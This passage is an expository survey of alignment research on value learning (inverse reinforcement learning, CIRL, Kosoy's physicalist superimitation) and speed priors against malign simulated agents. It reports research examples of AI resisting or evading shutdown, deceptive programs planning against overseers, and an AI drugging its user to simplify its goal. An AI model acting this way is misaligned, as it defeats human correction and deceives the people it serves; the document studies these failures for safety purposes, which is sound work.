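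If she drinks tea on twenty mornings to keep a friend company, the AI's odds that she likes tea reach e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, and it will keep bringing her tea after the friend has left. A careful designer could notice the problem, since the favoured hypothesis predicts tea on 73% of mornings and she drinks it on all of them. Raising α would make the prediction fit, but the model would still leave out the friend.

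### Cooperative IRL

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using ordinary IRL to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches someone want coffee in the morning may come to want coffee itself. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as an efficient expert. An expert who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

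"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" instead proposes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function. This function contains a parameter θ, which only the human knows. The designer supplies the set of possible values of θ, the formula that turns θ into rewards, and a prior that both players know.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each is worth 1.00. If the robot assumes she is an expert who maximizes the value of her own two items, it will respond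 to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world with 500 random reward functions, each built from 3 or 10 features. Demonstrations chosen to teach worked better than expert demonstrations on every measure. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed the human was moderately rational. It learned nothing when it assumed the human acted randomly, and when it assumed near-perfect behaviour, it could not tell apart the many reward functions that led to the same route. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption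 that the human is rational. The grid-world tests show that the method works when the true reward is among the robot's candidates, since every reward was a combination of features the robot already knew.

### Carey's faulty robots

A robot that is unsure about θ has a reason to obey when a human tells it to shut down, because the instruction is evidence that stopping is better than continuing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason to obey can disappear if the designer makes a mistake.

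In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one robot out of ten, a sign error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human recommends. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, which is too little to offset that loss.

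A shutdown option does not help, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and get 0.9 on average. But a robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too.

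The robots in these examples have a correct prior over θ but a wrong reward formula. Carey says the examples could be trivially modified so that a wrong prior causes the same problems. For instance, a robot with the correct formula and a prior that rules out θ = 1 would value the risky action at 2 and take it despite any protest.

One proposed safeguard is for the robot to follow human suggestions for a while and act independently only if its model has predicted those suggestions well. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as the same action. It predicts the human perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time.

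Carey's diagnosis resembles the argument for a universal prior. He thinks designers could rely on a robot's uncertainty to make it obey only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter. But he calls Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions "quite intractable", and recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the prior is wrong. The module would reduce the damage if the robot recovered the wrong utility function, but it would not itself recover one.

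### How far a wrong model of choice can distort the reward

Carey's examples contain deliberate errors, but every model of human choice is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors an IRL system can tolerate once it has unlimited data. A system that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. A system that uses the Boltzmann model still recovers a reward function with the right best policies if the person takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. It recovers the right ranking of all policies only if the designer got nothing wrong except α.

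None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (the rate at which later rewards lose value) or a wrong model of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result, contrary to what Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between reward functions from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. No error in the discount rate is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

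For example, suppose the AI assumes a person values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's. An investment that pays 900 now and costs 1,000 next year is then worth exactly zero, so the AI cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function contains it. If she actually values next year's rewards at 91%, the investment is worth −10 to her. If both amounts were a million times larger, it would be worth −10 million to her, and the AI still could not detect it.

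Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. The Boltzmann model with α = 1 predicts tea 50.025% of the time if tea is worth 0.001 more than coffee, and 49.975% of the time if coffee is worth 0.001 more. Yet an AI that maximises the first reward function always serves tea, and one that maximises the second never does. Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead the AI to infer an almost opposite reward function.

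These theorems cover the worst case, so they do not show that typical errors are large. Someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee also loses little when the AI brings the wrong one. Skalse and Abate add that designers may avoid some of the negative results by restricting the set of reward functions. A rule that excludes large rewards followed by negative rewards that nearly cancel them would deal with the investment example. If the true reward function is probably sparse (zero almost everywhere) and the AI looks for sparse ones, a guarantee for sparse reward functions will probably apply. But the restriction helps only if the remaining set contains the true reward function. A universal prior would keep the true reward function in the set and penalise complicated additions, though it would not correct a wrong discount rate.

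### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano argues that learning a better model of people would not be enough to remove these errors. He considers a simplified problem in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI must find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

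The table already predicts her perfectly, so more accuracy cannot help. An AI that copies it will design a city exactly as well as she would, with the same mistakes. To do better, the AI needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". The usual test of a model, whether it predicts well, does not separate her good decisions from her bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this conclusion by showing that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's planning from her rewards.

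Most existing error models add random noise to rational choice. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) offers a richer model, in which people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets an AI infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. But Christiano expects a complete account of human imperfection to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He adds that a principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue.

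In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano wrote that specifying how observations depend on preferences is very difficult, but that people who work on IRL expect to construct good enough models. In his reply, Armstrong gave an example of what a bad error model can do. Someone holds a man at gunpoint and tells him to report that he is perfectly happy. An AI that assumes people are always rational and truthful will conclude that the man enjoys being threatened.

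### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the term as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that an AI can maximise to produce better results than people could achieve themselves. Narrow value learning means learning the preferences involved in a particular task, such as how fast someone likes to be driven. Christiano thinks IRL can succeed in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act approximately rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

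Narrow learning might still contribute to the ambitious goal. A forum user who had worked on IRL wrote under Armstrong's post that its algorithms are meant to capture shorter-term preferences, not all of human value. On this view, AI assistants help people think and build the next generation of assistants, so no single system has to infer everything. The forum writer Wei Dai doubted that this would go smoothly, because he expected AI to speed up moral philosophy later than most other work. He thought nobody understands how people work out their values or how to recognise a correct answer.

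In the discussion of ambitious value learning, Wei Dai suggested a different approach, in which an AI could first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then infer a utility function only from lives that go that way. Another participant replied that this also contains a handwritten error model, which treats people as possibly mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too.

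### What "credible" would have to mean

IRL refutes the 2016 claim if a credible proposal is one that recovers the reward for a task, which is an ordinary use of the words. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe imitation as "recovering a utility function" under which near-optimal behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Their method and Ramachandran and Amir's both recover such a function without a list of programs. A reward function that makes a car drive well is useful even if it omits most of what the driver cares about.

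A stricter standard is to recover a utility function that an AI could safely maximise without limit. Christiano probably meant something like this, since the thread was about powerful AI and he considered goal inference outside narrow domains unsolved. No handwritten list of reward functions comes close to meeting this standard, because an AI that controlled an economy would sacrifice whatever the list left out.

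The claim about all credible proposals is still true on the stricter reading, but only because IRL no longer counts as one. If no existing proposal meets the standard, the claim is true only because there are no credible proposals for it to describe. IRL's failure also doesn't show that a universal prior would succeed, since an AI with a universal prior needs an error model too. Christiano could answer that his 2012 definition, which uses the universal prior, avoids the need to write an error model by letting the person reflect and correct her own mistakes. But he never considered that definition an adequate solution.

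The standard may be impossible for any single function to meet. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no agent that maximises one stream of reward can satisfy five standard conditions for accepting correction in every problem where it could shut down or tamper with its reward. It proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, with safety first. If this is right, maximising a single utility function without limit would be unsafe even if the AI recovered it perfectly.

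### What the handwritten prior covers

The prior in standard IRL systems covers only the reward function. Some designers also let the AI learn α or choose among several error models, but the designers list the possible values and models too.

This prior does not include all programs, and it does not weight them by length. Ng and Russell's penalty comes closest to the universal prior, because it halves a hypothesis's weight with each fixed increase in the total size of the rewards, much as the universal prior halves a program's weight with each extra bit. But the hypotheses it weights are tables with one reward for each situation. If a table leaves something out, such as the colleague's friend, data cannot correct the omission.

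The table keeps simulated agents out of the reward function, but not out of the AI's model of the world. The robot in the grid world received situations and actions directly, but in a kitchen it would need a learned model to extract them from camera images. The designer's list of rewards doesn't limit the prior used to learn that model.

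## Finding agents inside a physical model: Kosoy's physicalist proposal

Since the 2016 exchange, Kosoy has concentrated on the AI's model of the world, which remains vulnerable to simulators even if the rewards are listed by hand. She thinks simulators have an advantage because ordinary learning agents describe the world from the wrong point of view. Her proposal combines a theory of how an agent should represent a world that contains it with a procedure for finding the user in that world and inferring what the user wants.

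### The cost of a bridge rule

As in Christiano's camera example, each hypothesis of an agent that predicts its own inputs, such as AIXI, needs a bridge rule as well as the laws of physics. The bridge rule specifies where the agent's camera is in the physical world and how to translate particles or fields into pixel values. Kosoy and Appel argued in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws do.

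Physicists call a theory simple when its basic equations are short. As Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the same theory would be extremely complicated if written as equations for the colours on someone's retina. An AI that counts the bridge rule in a hypothesis's length therefore applies Occam's razor differently from scientists.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Daniel Filan an example of the odd beliefs that can result. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black, the AI might consider a hypothesis in which a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are black. That condition adds only a few bits to the hypothesis, because "all pixels black" is a short description of an input. But it takes many bits to specify the physical event, a towel covering one particular camera, and no physicist would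 expect that event to change the laws of nature.

Simulators can exploit the bridge rule by writing their forecasts somewhere that is easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. As an invented example, suppose the real laws take 500 bits and the rule for the camera takes 1,000, while the simulators' laws take 550 bits and their output rule takes 850. The simulators' hypothesis then takes 1,400 bits in total and the true one takes 1,500, so the simulators' hypothesis is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable despite its more complicated physics. Kosoy used the same factor in her conversation with Filan.

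Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that has to act may need far more experience than the number of bits it must learn suggests. A six-digit password contains about 20 bits, but an agent may need up to a million attempts to guess it. They are responding to the argument that 1,000 bits is not much to learn, since the bound on prediction errors allows only about one mistake per bit.

### Beliefs about physics and computations

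Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the world from no particular point of view. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical universe and the outputs of programs. The two parts depend on each other. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, the number on the screen must match the program's output.

The agent then looks for itself in the hypothesis. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. It checks whether the universe runs that program and on which inputs. Kosoy explained the test to Filan using an AI that would raise either its left or its right arm on seeing a red room. If the physical universe would look different depending on which arm the program selects, the universe contains the AI seeing a red room. Otherwise, the AI cannot conclude that anything is running it on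 that input. Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical operation behind this test the bridge transform. It is the same for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis needs its own bridge rule.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian assigns one probability to each event, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over that set. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 on heads has a worst-case expected value of 2, so the agent prefers a guaranteed payment of 4. If the true probability lies anywhere in the range, the agent's average result will be at least as good as the worst case it calculated.

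These sets weaken the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list, which was the most doubtful part of the argument for Christiano's claim. The truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, and a set can describe one regularity while leaving everything else open. Kosoy's example is a sequence with a pattern on even days and unknown behaviour on odd days. A Bayesian who wrongly treats the odd days as fair coin tosses may fail to learn even the pattern on the even days, but an infra-Bayesian can use a hypothesis that covers only the even days.

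### From PreDCA to physicalist superimitation

In 2022 Kosoy used this framework in a proposal called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that causally precede it. It classifies which precursor is the user, infers that user's utility function and acts to increase it. Kosoy later developed the proposal under the name physicalist superimitation. In the 2023 version, the AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

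Looking for agents in a model of the universe has an advantage over giving the AI a record of someone's behaviour, because a detected agent is a program and so has a response to every possible input. A record of behaviour doesn't show what the person would do in other circumstances, or the boundary between her and her surroundings. If the record came from sensors on her muscles, the AI might even learn about the sensors instead of the muscles.

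Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with one person so that it can identify her as the user. The person can see everything on the AI's terminal, and the AI watches her through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other observes, and at that stage the AI has no such connection to anyone else. The designers would have to make sure the room contained no other agents. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter with him.

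The AI serves the user as she was before it began to influence her. It therefore gains nothing by changing what she wants, unlike the AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's example, which drugs its user so that she pursues an easier goal.

### The measure of fit

Once the AI has found the user's program, it needs to know which utility function the program pursues. Kosoy's measure asks how rarely a policy drawn at random would do at least as well by a utility function U as the agent does. For an agent G,

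fit(G, U) = −log₂ P(a random policy scores at least as high by U as G does)

and the weight of U is proportional to

2^(fit(G, U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the description length of U. Each bit of fit doubles the weight of a utility function, and each bit of description halves it.

Suppose the colleague can choose tea or coffee on ten mornings and always takes tea. A policy that tosses a coin each morning has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking tea every time. If U gives 1 for each cup of tea and 0 for coffee, only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as she does, so the fit is 10 bits. If U gives 0 for everything, every policy does equally well and the fit is 0. The tea function can therefore be 10 bits longer than the zero function and still have the same weight. If it is only 6 bits longer, it has 2⁴, or 16, times the weight.

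The measure also deals with the degenerate explanations of her behaviour. A utility function on which she hates tea has no fit to offset the length of its description, because every random policy would do at least as well as hers. The zero function, on which she drinks tea from habit and wants nothing, also has no fit. The remaining degenerate function rewards whatever she does over her whole life. It fits perfectly, but its description has to include her policy.

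Suppose that the colleague's policy takes a million bits to describe. Kosoy draws the random policies with weights that favour short programs, so her policy has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Under any utility function, the chance that a random policy does at least as well as hers is therefore no smaller than that, so no function can have a fit above about a million bits. The function that rewards whatever she does also takes about a million bits to describe, so its fit minus its description length is about zero. A function that takes 100,000 bits to describe and has a fit of 300,000 bits does better, with a difference of 200,000 bits.

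Kosoy offers this kind of measure as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's view that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. It does not refute their theorem, because it assumes that agents score higher on their own utility functions than random policies would. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, though it is far shorter than a list of human biases.

A similar calculation detects agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* scores a program by finding the utility function and prior beliefs that best explain it as an agent, with a penalty for their description length. Kosoy interprets this score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. An ideal agent such as AIXI has an infinite score. She expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for programs with high scores, since there is no canonical way to assign a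 utility function to a rock.

Under this measure, a regular lapse can still count as a preference. Suppose the colleague who wants to give up sugar has 100 chances to take it. She refuses 60 times, but takes a lump the 40 times the bowl is next to the machine. About 3% of coin-tossing policies refuse at least 60 times, so "no sugar" has a fit of about 5 bits. "Sugar only when the bowl is near" matches all 100 choices and has a fit of 100 bits, which easily outweighs its longer description.

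Kosoy's general answer to examples of irrationality is that people who learn about a bias usually change their behaviour. She attributes these lapses to limited information or computing power, to errors that disappear under ideal conditions, or to noise. The AI has the user's whole program, including what the user would do after more thought, so the lapses might make up only a small part of the evidence. But if the user would keep taking the sugar however long she thought about it, she would count as wanting it under the measure.

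Even for perfect agents, the method may not identify a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, those functions must agree in a certain local sense. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

### Doing better than the user

Superimitation means pursuing an agent's goals significantly better than the agent does. The AI can infer a utility function exactly only from an ideal agent, which it can't improve on. For any other agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy therefore thinks the AI needs a definite advantage over the user. Extra sensors and actions would provide one, but she prefers faster computing, which she considers a better model of cognitive power.

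The AI must also combine its hypotheses, since different ones may contain different users. The simplest version averages the users' utilities, weighted by the prior, so the result depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function. To allow trades between users in different hypotheses, Kosoy suggests adding Nash bargaining, in which the AI maximises the product of the possible users' gains over a default policy. This also reduces the dependence on scale, because multiplying one user's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000 and leaves the choice unchanged. However, the default is the policy that averaging selected, so scale still has some influence.

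### What the simulators lose

With the invented figures above, removing the bridge rules leaves 500 bits for the real laws and 550 for the simulators' laws, so the real world is now ahead by a factor of 2⁵⁰. The simulators also gain nothing by making many copies of the AI. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent doesn't count copies that have the same history of observations, because there is no clear way to count them. She asked whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, is running one copy of a program or two. Ignoring such copies should weaken Wei Dai's argument that a trillion copies of our world would outweigh the original.

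Physicalism doesn't rule out the simulation hypothesis, which could still be more probable if the simulators' universe has simpler laws than ours. Kosoy wants the AI to believe the hypothesis only when the user would. She considers an AI aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, updated on whatever further evidence the AI has. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar conclusions.

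Ordinary agents can disagree about whether they are in a simulation. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to fake her observations than his, so she should give the possibility more credence than he does. But if Alice watches Bob closely, simulators who want to fool her must simulate him too. A physicalist Bob would know that this simulation also runs his program, so he should give it about as much credence as Alice does. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the AI could not become convinced of a simulation that the user had reason to dismiss.

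The simulators might use a crude imitation of the user that she would not recognise as herself. Kosoy replies that the imitation must be good enough to fool the AI, and that designers could also make the agent detector accept crude versions of the user. The second remedy is risky because an imitation accepted as the user might, like Mu's muman, have values that the simulators chose.

Kosoy also acknowledges that explicit physicalism may be less necessary than it seems, because an ordinary agent that can run programs and observe their outputs might discover physicalism as one of its own hypotheses. She thinks starting with physicalism would still have advantages, and that the theory would be needed anyway to analyse what such an agent comes to believe.

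### The monotonicity condition

The framework places an odd restriction on utility functions, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. A physicalist agent can never consider it worse for an additional program to run. For example, it can't object to a program that amounts to a person suffering, although it may value one that amounts to a person living happily.

It follows from the bridge transform and worst-case choice. An agent may be certain that the universe runs some program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of physics might reveal the program running at a smaller scale. If the agent wants to prevent a program from running, the worst case is always that the program runs anyway, so none of the agent's actions change the worst case.

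People do want to prevent suffering, and Kosoy has called this conflict the strongest objection to the framework. In 2023 she described several possible responses. One is to accept that people's values would satisfy the condition after enough reflection, though she admits this leads to some strange conclusions. Another is to develop a different kind of agent that describes the world from the user's point of view, but she had only an early sketch of this. A third is for the AI to translate the user's values into a form that satisfies the condition and ignore the user's wish that certain programs not run. Kosoy hopes this would matter little, since the AI would have no strong reason to run those programs, but she is far from confident. She later reported a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, which until then had been "by far the biggest issue with the framework".

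The framework also makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it, because utility depends only on which programs run and what they output. It therefore cannot represent a preference for real forests over an exact simulation of them. Kosoy told Filan that one can find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the worry that we might be simulated and therefore not real.

### Whether people have utility functions to find

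Some critics deny that a person is an agent with a utility function. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to consist of several agents, or has preferences that change over time, she would extend the theory, but only after working out the simpler case.

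However, astronomers can check a calculated centre of mass against the motion of the planets, whereas no comparable observation shows that an AI has inferred the right values.

A commenter on *Formalize the meaning of “a value system for a physicalist agent”* has a different doubt. They think solving cognitive science would be much harder than designing a reliable way to use predictions about people, for example by having an AI imitate them. They allow that research on physicalist agents might help to find a cautious method of inferring goals that does not commit to one prior or one model of irrationality, but they are not optimistic. Kosoy is more confident that values can be inferred from a person's program. She writes in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* that aligning a full superintelligence, through physicalist superimitation or something similar, may be easier than aligning a system restricted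 to a narrow task.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Physicalist superimitation was still informal in 2023, and Kosoy prioritized the theory it depends on. She planned to move from toy models to realistic ones before anyone built a system. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved any bounds on how quickly a physicalist agent learns.

More recent work has continued on the foundations. Kosoy's listed papers include one on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once, and one with Appel as first author on decisions made with sets of probability distributions. She also recorded lectures for new researchers and advertised for people to mentor in February 2025 and January 2026. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the programme still had more open problems ready to work on than researchers. The recent papers don't test whether the procedure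 can find a user. Such a test would require a formal version of the procedure and a computable substitute for its priors.

### Where description length remains

Kosoy disagreed with Christiano in the 2016 exchange, but her proposal supports his claim. It uses description length to weight hypotheses about the world, the policies used to measure fit, and utility functions. Kosoy told Filan that the prior over worlds should be analogous to Solomonoff's, though its hypotheses are sets of distributions. In the idealised theory, each prior therefore includes every computable candidate and favours short descriptions, which makes it close to the universal prior.

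An actual AI couldn't compute these priors, so Kosoy is looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior. It would still favour short descriptions, but in a language whose hypotheses are rich enough to describe the real world and simple enough that an AI can find good plans under each one. The paper on ambiguous online learning grew out of this search. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning methods such as transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, already learn with a prior of this kind.

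Each prior serves a different purpose, so replacing each one would cause a different problem. A handwritten list of utility functions would leave out whatever the designer forgot, as in inverse reinforcement learning, though the AI could still find the user. A handwritten list of possible worlds might not contain the user at all. Replacing the weights on policies with coin tosses would make the detection of agents unreliable. A machine that dispensed tea 1,000 times in a row would have a fit of 1,000 bits and would appear to value tea very strongly. With weights based on length, the machine's fit is very low, because "always dispense tea" is a short program that comes up often among the random policies.

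## Changing the prior to weaken simulated agents

Kosoy's physicalist proposal changes what a hypothesis describes but still measures simplicity by description length. Other researchers keep programs as the hypotheses and look for weights that would reduce simulators' influence. Running time is the obvious factor to consider first, since it doesn't affect a program's weight in the universal prior.

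### Penalising running time

Schmidhuber (2002) had a different complaint about the universal prior, which was that it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He did not consider such data simple in any intuitive sense. Under his alternative, the speed prior, all the data that take more than about n steps to compute share a total probability of 1/n. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant with a simpler formula:

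S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Dividing by t has the same effect as adding log₂ t to the program's length, so every doubling of the running time costs one bit.

Suppose program A has 1,000 bits and takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, while program B has 1,100 bits and takes 2⁵⁰ steps. The universal prior gives A 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of B. With the time penalty, A counts as 1,200 bits and B as 1,150, so B gets 2⁵⁰ times the weight of A. A might be a program in which simulators evolve and then forecast a camera's output, and B might model the room in front of the camera directly.

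The penalty is mild, because it is only 200 bits for a computation of 2²⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁶⁰. If the simulators led by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, as in Christiano's illustration, a 200-bit penalty would still leave them ahead by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

A time penalty also helps with computability because it eventually rules out short programs that run forever without printing x, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. If a search has already found a program whose length plus time penalty is 1,050 bits, it can abandon a 900-bit program after 2¹⁵⁰ steps, because that program can no longer do better. Even so, Filan and colleagues show that no algorithm computes their prior in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

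The guarantee about prediction errors still holds in a weaker form. If a program of L bits prints the first n bits of the true sequence in n² steps, then S(x) is at least 2^(−L)/n². Each mistake at least halves the probability assigned to the sequence, so the predictor makes at most L + 2 log₂ n mistakes. For a 1,000-bit program and a million observations, the limit is about 1,040 mistakes instead of 1,000. Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for random sequences whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time.

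### The burden on the true account of physics

The bound is useless if the true program is slow enough. If printing n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound becomes L + n mistakes, but no predictor can make more than n mistakes on n bits.

Our own physics may be slow in this way. Simulating N interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer by the straightforward method requires tracking at least 2^N numbers, which adds a penalty of at least N bits. For the Earth's roughly 10⁵¹ electrons, the penalty would be about 10⁵¹ bits. Simulators who live in something like the Game of Life have physics that takes much less computation, so a penalty aimed at them could fall more heavily on the true physics. Schmidhuber, by contrast, assumes on the website Serious Science that the program behind the whole history of our universe was itself drawn from the speed prior or a similar one, which would make true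 physics relatively fast to compute.

However, an AI may not need exact physics. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor hopes that a time-penalised learner would model only the person in the room, without a surrounding universe that might contain aliens. But a fast and accurate model of a person may require a very long program.

Christiano developed this objection in a 2019 discussion with Michael Cohen, who had designed an AI with a time-penalised prior. Suppose, with invented figures, that our physics takes 500 bits to describe and a fast approximation of a person takes a million. Another program might use 500 bits to describe a simple universe where scientists evolve and 500 more to tell them our physics. If they need 2³⁰⁰ steps to evolve and work out the approximation for themselves, the time penalty adds 300 bits, for a total of 1,300.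 The prior would therefore strongly favour this program over the direct approximation, even though the scientists in it are agents who can later deceive.

Cohen replied that a program that only does the science should be shorter than one that does the science and then deceives. Christiano asked for an example of such a program that no agent would beat on speed or length. Cohen suggested a powerful search algorithm with a short description, but still put the chance that agents would dominate his version of the prior at about one in five.

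A stronger penalty on running time might exclude the scientists. Christiano thought the argument for safety was good only if the designer cared about running time and not simplicity. Yet a prior that rewards only speed favours a table of stored answers, which cannot predict anything new. The forum writer Wei Dai doubted that designers could find a safe setting in between, since they could not use trial and error. Cohen proposed starting with a penalty so harsh that the AI predicts at random, then relaxing it gradually. Wei Dai then noticed that the penalty in Cohen's design stayed fixed while the rewards for accuracy accumulated. If a slow model starts 1,000 bits behind and gains one bit per episode, it catches up after 1,000 episodes. Cohen's published version of 2020 used a different prior, and its safety argument relied on an assumption about memory. Christiano's bounded measures of 2011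 could also have limited memory.

### Fast programs that deceive

Taylor doubts that the speed prior would work even against simulators with slow physics, because a program can take them into account without running their universe. It can reason abstractly about the probability that the Earth is one of many copies built by aliens, and this reasoning may need little code and run quickly. One commenter asked how the program could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them. This resembles nostalgebraist's objection, and the answer again depends on how much a reasoner can infer about simulators without running them.

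The muman example raises the same issue for values. If the AI can work out Mu's values only by running Mu's world for 2⁶⁰ steps, the time penalty for the muman hypothesis is 60 bits. If the description "whatever a typical simulator would want" is specific enough, the penalty is close to zero.

Researchers have also considered speed penalties as a defence against deception by trained AI systems. The survey *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* compares a deceptive program to an employee who thinks about winning promotion and replacing the boss as well as about the task. The extra thinking takes time, so the fastest program that does the task should be honest. The survey calls this a conjecture and raises a serious objection. For a wide enough range of tasks, the fastest solution may be to search for a suitable program each time, and the fastest search may select simple programs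 instead of fast ones. Penalising the outer program's running time would then bring back a preference for simplicity, with its risk of deception, in the inner program.

According to the survey, Paul Colognese argued that penalising the average running time is safer than penalising the maximum. If the hardest question needs 1,000 steps and an easy one needs 100, a penalty on the maximum leaves 900 steps for deceptive planning on the easy one, while a penalty on the average counts those steps. But either penalty may favour shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations.

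Measuring programs as circuits would penalize computation far more heavily. A program can repeat one instruction a billion times without getting longer, whereas a circuit needs separate components for each repetition. A computation of 2⁵⁰ steps could require around 2⁵⁰ components, so if each component added at least a bit, the penalty would be around 2⁵⁰ bits instead of 50. Christiano considered it an open question whether such a large penalty would avoid all problems of this kind. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) bases a prior on circuits because nobody has an effective way to search the space of Turing machines. Some neural networks penalize computation in a similar way.

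*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a more hopeful view of limits on running time in general. It points out that the malign-prior argument concerns an uncomputable ideal, and that polynomial-time approximations could be completely fine. That may be true, but a time limit alone does not establish it, as the scientists in Christiano's argument show.

### Giving the learner the simulators' knowledge

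In Taylor's example, humans ask a learner to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Simulators can use the fact that this prediction matters (Christiano's anthropic update), but ordinary Solomonoff induction starts without that information.

As a correction, Taylor discusses a "naturalized" form of Solomonoff induction, which would treat the learner as part of the world and let it use the same information as the simulators. If a million learners in a universe face important decisions, singling out one takes about 20 bits for both the honest hypothesis and the simulators. In a comment under the essay, Kosoy suggested an indirect way to do this. Hypotheses could refer to the AI's own source code using few bits, which would make "look for the place where this code is running" a short instruction. The designer could also supply models of physics without counting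 their full length against the hypotheses that use them.

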